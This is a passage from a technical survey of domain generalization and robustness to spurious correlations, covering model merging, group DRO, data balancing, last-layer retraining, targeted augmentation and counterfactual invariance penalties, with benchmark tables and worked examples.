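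Merging makes more sense when the training data are unavailable, for example when hospitals share their trained networks but not their patients' scans. Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*. They started from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and trained a separate copy on each domain. They then merged all the copies except the one for the test domain, without using any data.

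Their analysis found that copies trained on different domains change the pretrained weights in much more similar directions than copies trained on unrelated tasks do. They argue that these overlapping changes interfere with each other when merged. Their method, SCORE, handles each layer separately:

1. It subtracts the pretrained weights from each copy's weights, which gives one matrix of changes $\Delta_d$ per domain.
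2. It finds the directions in which each matrix has the strongest effect and combines them into shared sets of output directions $U$ and input directions $V$.
3. It rewrites each domain's changes in terms of these directions, as $U^{\top}\Delta_d V$. The diagonal entries measure how strongly the domain uses each shared direction, and the other entries mix different directions.
4. It keeps the diagonal and removes those other entries that lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from their mean.
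5. It adds up the results for all domains, converts them back into weights and adds them to the pretrained network.

On eight datasets with 49 domains in total, SCORE averaged 65.7% accuracy with the smallest CLIP network. The best earlier merging method averaged 65.0%, an ensemble of the separate copies 64.6%, and CLIP without further training 55.6%. The fourth step is essential, because accuracy falls to 7.6% if all the entries are kept. Simply adding up the domains' changes averaged 42.5%, which is worse than CLIP without further training.

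Almost four fifths of SCORE's gain over untrained CLIP comes from three datasets: the wildlife cameras, skin lesions and retina scans. CLIP scores below 25% on each, so any relevant training could help a lot. On PACS, where CLIP already scores 94.9%, SCORE adds less than a point.

Chaves and colleagues study a setting where nobody has access to the pooled data, so their main comparison doesn't include a network trained on it. Their results show that merging is a good use of existing networks, but not that it beats ERM. The DomainNet experiment suggests that a user who has the data should pool it and average the weights from a single training run on it.

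### Do newer methods beat an averaged baseline?

Some recent papers still compare new methods mainly with unaveraged training. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) introduced GENIE, an optimizer that rescales updates to keep a small group of weights from dominating training. With a ResNet-50, its mean accuracy over the five DomainBed datasets was 66.9%. The main comparison lists nine other optimizers, including Adam at 63.3% and SAM at 64.1%, but no weight averaging.

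SWAD had matched GENIE's average of 66.9% four years earlier, and the moving average of weights reached 67.1% when Ramé and colleagues trained the last layer first. GENIE is ahead of SWAD by 2.0 points on the wildlife cameras and 1.6 on VLCS, but behind by 2.4 on DomainNet. Averaging the weights along a GENIE run might therefore beat both methods, or it might fall short, as it did with SAM, if GENIE also makes the checkpoints more alike. The comparisons that Cho and colleagues emphasize do not settle this.

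## How much of the win from group labels comes from the labels themselves?

Training with group labels has beaten ERM by as much as 41 points in worst-group accuracy, on the kind of photographs where invariance penalties gained almost nothing. Most of that gain comes from the labels. The best-known method that uses them, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss on the worst group. On four standard datasets, just balancing the groups achieves about nine tenths of group DRO's gain over ERM that uses no group labels. Using the labels only to choose ERM's hyperparameters achieves more than two thirds of that gain.

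### What a group label adds to a domain label

Unlike a domain label, a group label such as "cow on sand" identifies the spurious feature. To assign group labels, someone must already know which attribute is spurious and record its value for every example.

On Colored MNIST, minimizing the largest risk over the two training domains still gives a classifier that uses color. Minimizing the largest risk over four groups of the same images, divided by label and color, gives one that uses shape. This is because the color rule is always wrong in the two groups where color disagrees with the label, while the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in every group. Balancing the groups also works, because color then agrees with the label only half the time.

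The problem is also easier than domain generalization, because the training data usually contain some examples of every group in the test data, though in different proportions.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced both Waterbirds and the version of group DRO that most later work uses in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training data, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, gender is the spurious attribute because only 2% of the men are blond.

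| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | Woman, not blond | 71,629 (44.0%) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | Man, not blond | 66,874 (41.1%) |
| Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | Woman, blond | 22,880 (14.1%) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | Man, blond | 1,387 (0.9%) |

In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the validation set contains a far larger share of the rare combinations than a random sample of the training data would. Sagawa and colleagues chose this design to make comparisons more stable, and they warn that tuning would be noisier with a skewed validation set.

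### How group DRO works

Let $R_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$ of a network with weights $\theta$. Group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta),$$

where the group weights $q_g$ are not negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group.

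Training updates the group weights and the network together. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network with the example's gradient, multiplied by the group's weight.

In practice each step uses a batch of examples. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, all four weights start at 0.25, and a batch gives the losses in the table. The last column shows each group's weight in ERM, which is its share of the training data.

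| Group | Loss | Factor $e^{\eta\ell}$ | New weight | Weight after 20 such updates | Weight in ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.237 | 0.047 | 0.730 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 1.020 | 0.240 | 0.057 | 0.220 |
| Landbird on water | 0.6 | 1.062 | 0.250 | 0.127 | 0.038 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 1.162 | 0.273 | 0.769 | 0.012 |

One update changes little, but if the losses stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have 77% of the weight after 20 updates. In real training, their loss falls as their weight rises, so the weight grows more slowly. With ERM's weights, the average loss is only 0.16, so a network can do very badly on waterbirds on land and still have a low average loss.

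An earlier algorithm trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found this sometimes unstable, so they adjust the group weights gradually.

### Why large networks also need regularization

A large network can memorize every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to minimize. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to this point on CelebA and got 41.1% worst-group accuracy on the test data with both ERM and group DRO.

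They then prevented memorization in two ways. One was to penalize large network weights, at 1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. The other was to stop training after one pass through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, until convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
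| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One pass through the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

When a network can't fit every example, ERM concentrates the errors in the small groups, where they add the least to the average loss, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Regularization therefore lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy even further, and part of the 79-point gap on Waterbirds in the last row comes from settings that are bad for ERM.

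Small groups generalize worse than large ones, even with strong regularization. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

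### The size of the win

In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They included a simpler method that uses the same group labels to sample every group equally often and otherwise trains like ERM. In the MultiNLI dataset, the task is to tell whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are the spurious attribute because they are common in contradictions.

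| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Group DRO beats ERM on the worst group by 27.7, 41.1 and 11.3 points on the three datasets. Equal sampling gets more than 85% of that gain on the two image datasets, but it does slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

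There is a theoretical reason to expect weighting to do nearly as well as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, some fixed weighting of the data makes group DRO's solution optimal for ordinary weighted training, so group DRO is then only a way to find those weights. Neural network losses are not convex, so such weights may not exist. In the paper's example with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to 1.0.

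### Balancing the groups without a new objective

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested balancing more thoroughly. They tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method, ran each five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and its spurious attributes are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

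Reweighting makes each class or group equally common in the training batches. Subsampling discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. The last column gives the average when Idrissi and colleagues instead chose the settings by ordinary validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average without validation group labels |
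|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Reweight classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Reweight groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsample groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

With a wider hyperparameter search, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA than in the earlier comparison. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks to 1.6 points on Waterbirds, which is within the margin of error, and to 7.2 points on CelebA. Much of the original lead therefore came from comparing group DRO with a baseline that could have been tuned better.

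Group DRO averages only 1.7 points more than subsampling, and all of that lead comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling is 0.9 points ahead on average. Subsampling uses just 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, and an epoch of training takes 5 minutes instead of 39. Qiao and Low likewise found that ERM matches the alternatives when it has the same group information.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest why MultiNLI is different. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, so the spurious attribute helps classify few examples and a network must learn other features anyway. Balancing by subsampling removes a mild correlation but discards more than 95% of the data. Group DRO can give the small groups only as much extra weight as they need.

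Balancing the classes beats ERM by 2.7 points on average and needs no group labels. This works when the smallest group belongs to the rarer class. On CelebA, giving blond and non-blond people equal total weight raises the weight of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, the gain is only 0.4 points.

Subsampling also depends less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues removed early stopping and strong weight penalties, subsampling lost 1.5 points, group DRO lost 10.3, and reweighting groups lost 12. Linear problems with separable classes help explain the difference. In these problems, long training leads to the maximum-margin classifier whatever positive weights the examples have, because that classifier depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. Subsampling can remove those examples and so change the classifier.

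### What deep feature reweighting implies about ERM

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, got gains similar to group DRO's without changing how the network learns its features. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
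2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels, equally many from each group, and record the network's features for each one.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty that removes features of little use.
5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

They used the validation set for this. On Waterbirds, it provides about 500 balanced images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

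Suppose a network has a bird feature $b$, equal to $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, and a background feature $c$, equal to $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. If ERM's last layer computes $b + 1.5c$, a waterbird on land gets $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the network misclassifies it as a landbird. In balanced data, the background doesn't help predict the bird type, so the new layer gives $c$ a weight near zero and the output becomes positive. Retraining the layer can fix the error only if the network already has a feature for the bird.

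Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. For a network trained with no birds on the wrong background, accuracy rose from 38.4% on ordinary images to 94% on grey ones. A network trained on balanced data reached 94.7% on grey images, so the spurious correlation had hardly damaged the bird features. They also found that the network's output for a picture is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the small example.

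ERM can therefore learn the invariant feature and still make predictions that follow the spurious one. The same happened on a five-class version of colored digits. When color matched the class 99.5% of the time, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0%, and training a new last layer raised it to 80.4%. A network trained on data with no correlation between color and class reached 94.5%, so in this extreme case some of the shape information was missing from ERM's features or hard to extract from them.

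The finding is also limited because, on Waterbirds, the bird features come largely from pretraining. DFR reached 53.9% there without ImageNet pretraining, but 88.7% with ImageNet features and no ERM training on Waterbirds. On CelebA, which has over 30 times as many images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining.

Useful information can also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, selected features from all layers and reported significant improvements on several benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify objects by shape instead of texture. A new last layer raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on images without normal textures raised it to 81%.

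The balanced examples should also be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training images to fit the last layer, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% instead of 88.3%. Accuracy was 89.0% when they left blond men out of ERM training and used them only to fit the last layer. Their explanation is that a network's features for images it trained on differ from its features for new images of the same group, so a last layer fitted to the training images works poorly on new ones.

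### How the gain shrinks with fewer labels

In the averages from Idrissi and colleagues, group labels help more on the validation data than on the training data. ERM scores 57.9% without any group labels and 73.5% with them on the validation data alone, even though it uses them only to choose its settings and when to stop. With group labels on the training data alone, group DRO scores 65.6% and subsampling 68.4%. With labels on both, group DRO reaches 80.5%. Labeling the validation data also takes less work, because there are usually fewer validation examples.

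Other methods use a small set of group labels more fully or try to infer the missing ones. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly with ERM, treats its mistakes as likely members of small groups, and trains a second network with those examples repeated many times. Correct-n-Contrast finds such examples in a similar way and adds a loss that compares the features of different examples. Spread Spurious Attribute uses labeled validation data to predict the group labels of the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues, who took several of them from earlier papers.

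| Group labels available | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation data | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Validation data, for training and tuning | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Validation data, for training and tuning | Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Validation data, for tuning only | Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Validation data, for tuning only | JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 |
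| None | ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 |

Removing group labels from the training set barely reduces performance if the method can train on the labeled validation data. On CelebA, Correct-n-Contrast comes close to group DRO using group labels only for tuning. But the comparison with ERM in the last row overstates the benefit of inferring groups, because that ERM did not use the validation group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods with the same labels, JTT averaged 74.1% and ERM 73.5%.

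Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, worked out when mistakes are a good guide to groups. Suppose the spurious attribute agrees with the class for a share $\rho$ of the examples, and the first network's predictions follow the attribute except with probability $\epsilon$. The share of its mistakes that come from the minority groups is then

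$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority-group examples make up $0.049/0.068 \approx 72\%$ of the first network's mistakes, compared with 5% of all examples. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, they make up only 17% of the mistakes. The first network must therefore rely heavily on the spurious feature for its mistakes to identify the groups well, and the mistakes are less informative when that feature is hard to learn.

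Garg and colleagues use this idea without any group labels. Their method repeatedly sends misclassified examples to a separate branch of the network and uses the worst accuracy among the inferred groups to determine when to stop splitting. These branches collected 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. They report worst-group accuracy that matches or approaches that of the best earlier methods, which suggests that inferred groups can sometimes replace validation labels too.

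### When only a few images show the exception

The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 training images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested much smaller groups. Eight of their nine settings had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The ninth setting used about 1,200 microscope images of ovarian follicles, where a follicle's size is a misleading sign of its maturity.

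In each setting, every correction method was applied to the same small network, which was trained from scratch with ERM. The table gives worst-group accuracy with true group labels. In the "both classes" settings, the spurious attribute matches the class for 98% of the examples in each class. In the "one class" settings, it is skewed in one class and evenly split in the other.

| Setting | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
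|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of squares, both classes | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Brightness of squares, one class | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling faces with a watermark, both classes | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling faces with a watermark, one class | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond hair and gender, both classes | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Blond hair and gender, one class | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Tumor tissue from two hospitals, both classes | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
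| Tumor tissue from two hospitals, one class | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO beats DFR in seven of the nine settings and averages 48.4% against DFR's 35.8%. By average accuracy over the four groups, which Delzer and Bender treat as the main measure, Group DRO leads in only five settings and averages 71.3% against DFR's 68.8%.

This ranking partly reflects how the methods were tested. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender fitted DFR's last layer to images the network had already trained on, and in most settings they used only 32. They say this probably made DFR less effective, which is consistent with the drop on CelebA when Kirichenko and colleagues reused training images. DFR did best on the follicles, where it had 372 images. DFR also had no pretrained features to work with, while group DRO could update every layer.

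The validation sets were so small that tuning was unreliable for all the methods. When a minority group has two images, one changed prediction moves that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5.

Delzer and Bender also inferred group labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. They could not get usable labels in four of the nine settings. In the other five, using inferred labels cut DFR's average gain over ERM from 5.9 to 2.0 points and group DRO's from 7.3 to 6.5, measured by accuracy averaged over the groups. Finding some of the clusters took extensive searching, which would be harder without already knowing the spurious attribute.

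Their most accurate method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels but relies on information from a teacher. It edits each image until the network's prediction changes. If the teacher judges that the true class is still the same, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. This method averaged 84.1% accuracy over the groups, but the teacher was a network trained on balanced data for the same task, standing in for a human expert.

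### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

Group DRO assumes that the test data are a new mixture of groups that the training data already contain and the labels correctly name. For any such mixture,

$$\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) \le \max_g R_g(\theta),$$

so a network with a low loss in its worst group has a low average loss too. This holds for true group losses, which a small training group estimates poorly. It does not cover a waterbird on a city street, or land backgrounds that look different from those in training. Balancing and DFR have the same limit, and none of these methods can learn from a group with no examples.

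These gains come with lower accuracy on data that resemble the training set. Group DRO lost between 1.4 and 3.5 points of average accuracy in the main comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. DFR lost 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of groups expected at test time. The CelebA figures from Sagawa and colleagues imply that group DRO has higher average accuracy than ERM once blond men make up more than about 5% of the test images, compared with 0.9% in training. This assumes that blond men are the worst group for both methods and that accuracy on everyone else stays fixed. Below that 5% share, ERM is better on average but still misclassifies about half of the blond men.

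Group labels do not protect against a spurious attribute that nobody has listed. Suppose the Waterbirds photographs also carried a watermark that matched the type of bird in 95% of the images in every group. A rule based on the watermark would be wrong 5% of the time in each group. If the best rule based on the bird were wrong 9% of the time in its worst group, group DRO would favor the watermark rule. Balancing the four groups or fitting a new last layer to balanced images would leave the watermark just as predictive. If the correlation between watermark and bird type reversed at test time, the watermark rule would be wrong 95% of the time.

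Replacing the relevant attribute with a close substitute does less harm than leaving it out. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM with the same kind of regularization. Lipstick is closely correlated with gender, so the labels still contained most of the relevant information. If neither the relevant attribute nor a close substitute were labeled, worst-group accuracy on the validation data could be high even though the network relied on the wrong feature.

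## What can be gained by knowing in advance what will change?

A designer who knows which property of the data will change can sometimes beat ERM by more than any general-purpose method does. On tissue slides from unseen hospitals, for example, randomizing the stain colors during training gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. Designers can build this knowledge into the training images, a penalty or an extra input at test time. All three approaches fail or gain less if the designer is wrong about the shift, and the designer cannot always detect the mistake using data from the training domains.

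### Augmentation as the removal of a feature

Anyone who knows that color will change in Colored MNIST can recolor each training digit red or green at random, with equal probability. ERM then learns shape without a penalty or domain labels, much as it does on grayscale digits.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way to remove features. In their two datasets of digit images, the experimenters created the shift themselves and so know which features will carry over. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out using that knowledge on these datasets.

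On the other datasets, DomainBed randomly changes the colors of training images and turns 10% of them gray. So ERM already benefits there from a guess about what will vary. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list strong augmentation among four likely reasons why their ERM beat earlier published results.

Random recoloring assumes that color never helps to predict the label. This is true of the digits, but a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones would lose its best feature.

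### Targeted augmentation

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied properties that vary between domains but are still useful in new ones. They sort the properties of an input by whether they vary between domains and whether they predict the label across the whole population of domains. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the four kinds are:

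| | Predicts the species | Does not predict the species |
|---|---|---|
| Similar at every camera | The animal's appearance | The direction the animal faces |
| Varies between cameras | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Background details, such as the number of trees |

Habitat helps identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden, since a large gray shape in a Kenyan savanna may be an elephant but one in a Guatemalan forest is not. Generic augmentations, such as mirror images, change only what is unrelated to both species and location. Augmentations meant to make a model ignore location randomize everything that varies between locations, including habitat. A targeted augmentation randomizes only the background details that don't help identify the animal.

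Background details are unrelated to species across all possible cameras, but with few training cameras some of them match certain species by chance. More photographs from the same cameras do not remove these coincidences. Gao and colleagues analyzed this in a linear regression model with unlimited data from each of $D$ training domains. Let $p$ be the number of features that vary by domain, and $p_r$ the number of those that are useful. Let $C$ be the cost of ignoring all the useful ones, measured as extra squared error compared with the best possible predictor. The expected extra error is then:

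- exactly $C$ with domain-invariant augmentation, however many domains there are;
- at least $C\,(1 - D/p)$ with no augmentation or a generic one, if $D < p$;
- at most $C\left(\dfrac{1}{D} + \dfrac{2(p_r+2)\ln(4Dp_r)}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$ with targeted augmentation.

Here $\gamma^2$ measures the variation between domains relative to the variation within them and must exceed 1. The number $r$ lies between 0 and 1, and the last bound holds if $D > 2(p_r+2)\ln(4Dp_r)/(1-r)^2$. With 5 useful features, 500 spurious ones, $\gamma^2 = 10$, 250 training domains and $r = 0.3$, the extra error is at most 3.4% of $C$ with targeted augmentation and at least 50% of $C$ without it.

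Gao and colleagues then designed an augmentation for each of three real datasets:

- For wildlife cameras, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also photographed that species. This changes the details but roughly keeps the habitat.
- For tissue slides, they randomly changed the strength of the two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, that laboratories use to stain tissue. The shapes of the cells, which help to identify tumors, stay the same.
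- For bird calls, they pasted each call into another recording from the same region and varied the volume settings. The insects in the background still indicate the habitat.

The competing methods included generic augmentations, IRM, CORAL and DANN. The table gives macro F1 on unseen cameras and microphones. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, and macro F1 averages it over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

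| Dataset | No augmentation | Best competing method | Pasting onto any background | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Bird calls | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

The fourth column shows the results when the designer wrongly assumes that habitat is spurious. This mistake lowers the score by 1.8 points on the cameras and 4.1 on the bird calls, but the score is still higher than that of every competing method. Most of the gain therefore comes from breaking the link with individual backgrounds, and keeping the habitat adds the rest.

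Choosing the worse augmentation is a mistake that is hard to notice without data from new domains. On new recordings from the training microphones, pasting calls into any region scored 76.0 and pasting them only within their own region scored 75.6, so validation on the training domains would choose the worse augmentation. On the wildlife cameras, it would choose correctly, since the targeted version scored 50.2 and the other scored 47.1.

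Two of these augmentations also need labels that ERM without augmentation does not use. Cutting out animals requires an outline of each one, and moving bird calls requires boxes that mark the time and pitch of each call.

### Stain augmentation in a large comparison

In *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) compared 30 algorithms on images of stained tissue. They extended DomainBed, used training-domain validation and held out each domain in turn. Each algorithm got three random settings and three runs per setting, for 7,560 training runs in total.

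The first task is to find breast cancer in lymph nodes from five hospitals. The second is to tell dividing cells from lookalikes in five tumor types, three of them from dogs. The third is to find tumors in four human cancers, with each cancer as its own domain. The table gives F1 in percent for stain augmentation and some of the general algorithms.

| Method | Lymph nodes | Dividing cells | Four cancers | Average |
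|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| ARM | 94.5 | 73.4 | 88.6 | 85.5 |
| Stain normalization | 92.9 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 |
| CORAL | 95.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
| V-REx | 93.8 | 74.3 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| ERM | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| IRM | 94.7 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 82.1 |
| DANN | 91.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 80.9 |

Stain augmentation is ordinary ERM on altered images, yet it beat every algorithm that starts from the same pretrained network. ARM, which came closest, adapts to unlabeled images from the test domain when it makes predictions. Only ERM with a network pretrained on tissue images had a higher average (87.7), and some of those images came from the same archive as the four-cancer data.

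Most of stain augmentation's 3.9-point lead over ERM comes from the four-cancer dataset, where it leads by 9.7 points, and part of that may be due to a weak baseline. When Zamanitajeddin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3% of the four-cancer images, ERM scored 87.3, almost ten points higher than on the full set, and stain augmentation scored 87.4. All runs made about 30 passes through their data, so those on the full set made over 30 times as many updates, and ERM may have trained too long there. Averaged over reduced versions of all three datasets, stain augmentation led ERM by 0.8 points.

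The lead on lymph nodes is also much smaller than the 15 points Gao and colleagues found on the same collection. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues trained on four hospitals instead of three and started from ImageNet weights, both of which should help ERM. DomainBed's usual color changes may also have given ERM part of the benefit.

On dividing cells, stain augmentation led by only 1.3 points. *RSC*, a general method that hides the network's most predictive features during training, came within 0.3 points. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), a survey with an earlier benchmark on these data, also reports this result. Besides the change in color, the tumor types look different, the share of dividing cells varies, and experts disagree about which cells are dividing. A designer who correctly anticipates one shift but overlooks others will see a small gain like this one.

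How the designer removes the feature matters too. Stain normalization, which converts every image to the colors of one reference image, scored 2.5 points below ERM on lymph nodes, even though color is the main difference between those hospitals' images. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues recommend augmentation instead, because normalization adds a processing step and is sometimes unstable.

### Why the right penalty depends on cause and effect

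Recoloring a digit is easy, but rewriting a review so that only its sentiment changes is hard. If the training data include the spurious attribute, a designer can instead add a penalty that makes the predictions statistically independent of it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed that this independence requirement has two versions and that the causal structure of the data determines which is right.

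Let $Z$ be the attribute, $Y$ the label and $f(X)$ the prediction. The marginal condition, $f(X) \perp Z$, requires the predictions to have the same distribution for every value of $Z$. The conditional condition, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, requires this only among examples with the same label. Veitch and colleagues enforce either one with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty, which alignment methods also use. They compare distributions across attribute values instead of across domains, so a single training domain is enough.

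Their goal is a predictor whose output would stay the same if only $Z$ changed. Nobody can observe that directly, but it implies one of the two conditions:

| Causal direction | Why $Z$ and $Y$ are linked | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input, as when a star rating shapes a film review | Common cause or selection | Conditional |
| The input causes the label, as when a review earns "helpful" votes | Common cause | Marginal |
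| The input causes the label | Selection | Conditional |

Selection means that an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both $Z$ and $Y$, for instance when the dataset contains only films with many reviews. The last row also requires that, once $Z$ is known, the parts of the input unaffected by $Z$ contain everything useful about the label.

An example of the second row shows how the wrong condition does harm. Suppose a third of product reviews are low quality, a third medium and a third high. Half of the reviews are about books, whose buyers vote generously. High-quality reviews always count as helpful, medium ones only if they are about books, and low-quality ones never. In the training data, book reviews are positive and all others are negative, so product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes.

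One possible rule calls only high-quality reviews helpful. Another also accepts medium-quality reviews if they are positive.

| | Quality only | Quality and sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 17% | 0% |
| Error if book reviews become negative and others positive | 17% | 33% |
| Share called helpful, positive and negative reviews | 33% and 33% | 67% and 33% |
| The same among truly helpful reviews | 50% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

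The third line shows that only the quality rule meets the marginal condition. The fourth shows that the sentiment rule meets the conditional condition. The quality rule violates it because a helpful review outside the book category must be of high quality, so quality and sentiment are related among helpful reviews. A conditional penalty would therefore favor the sentiment rule, which fails when the pattern reverses.

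Enforcing the marginal condition does harm when the label causes the input, for the same reason that aligning features does harm when class frequencies differ between hospitals. If comedies get good ratings more often than horror films, even a perfect predictor of the rating violates the condition.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. Sentiment was the spurious attribute. In one task, the label was whether readers found the review helpful, which the text causes. In the other, the label was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which influences the text. They varied the link between sentiment and label in the test data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the link reversed, and on the helpfulness task it dropped below chance. The matching penalty gave the most robust predictions in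 both tasks, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training set.

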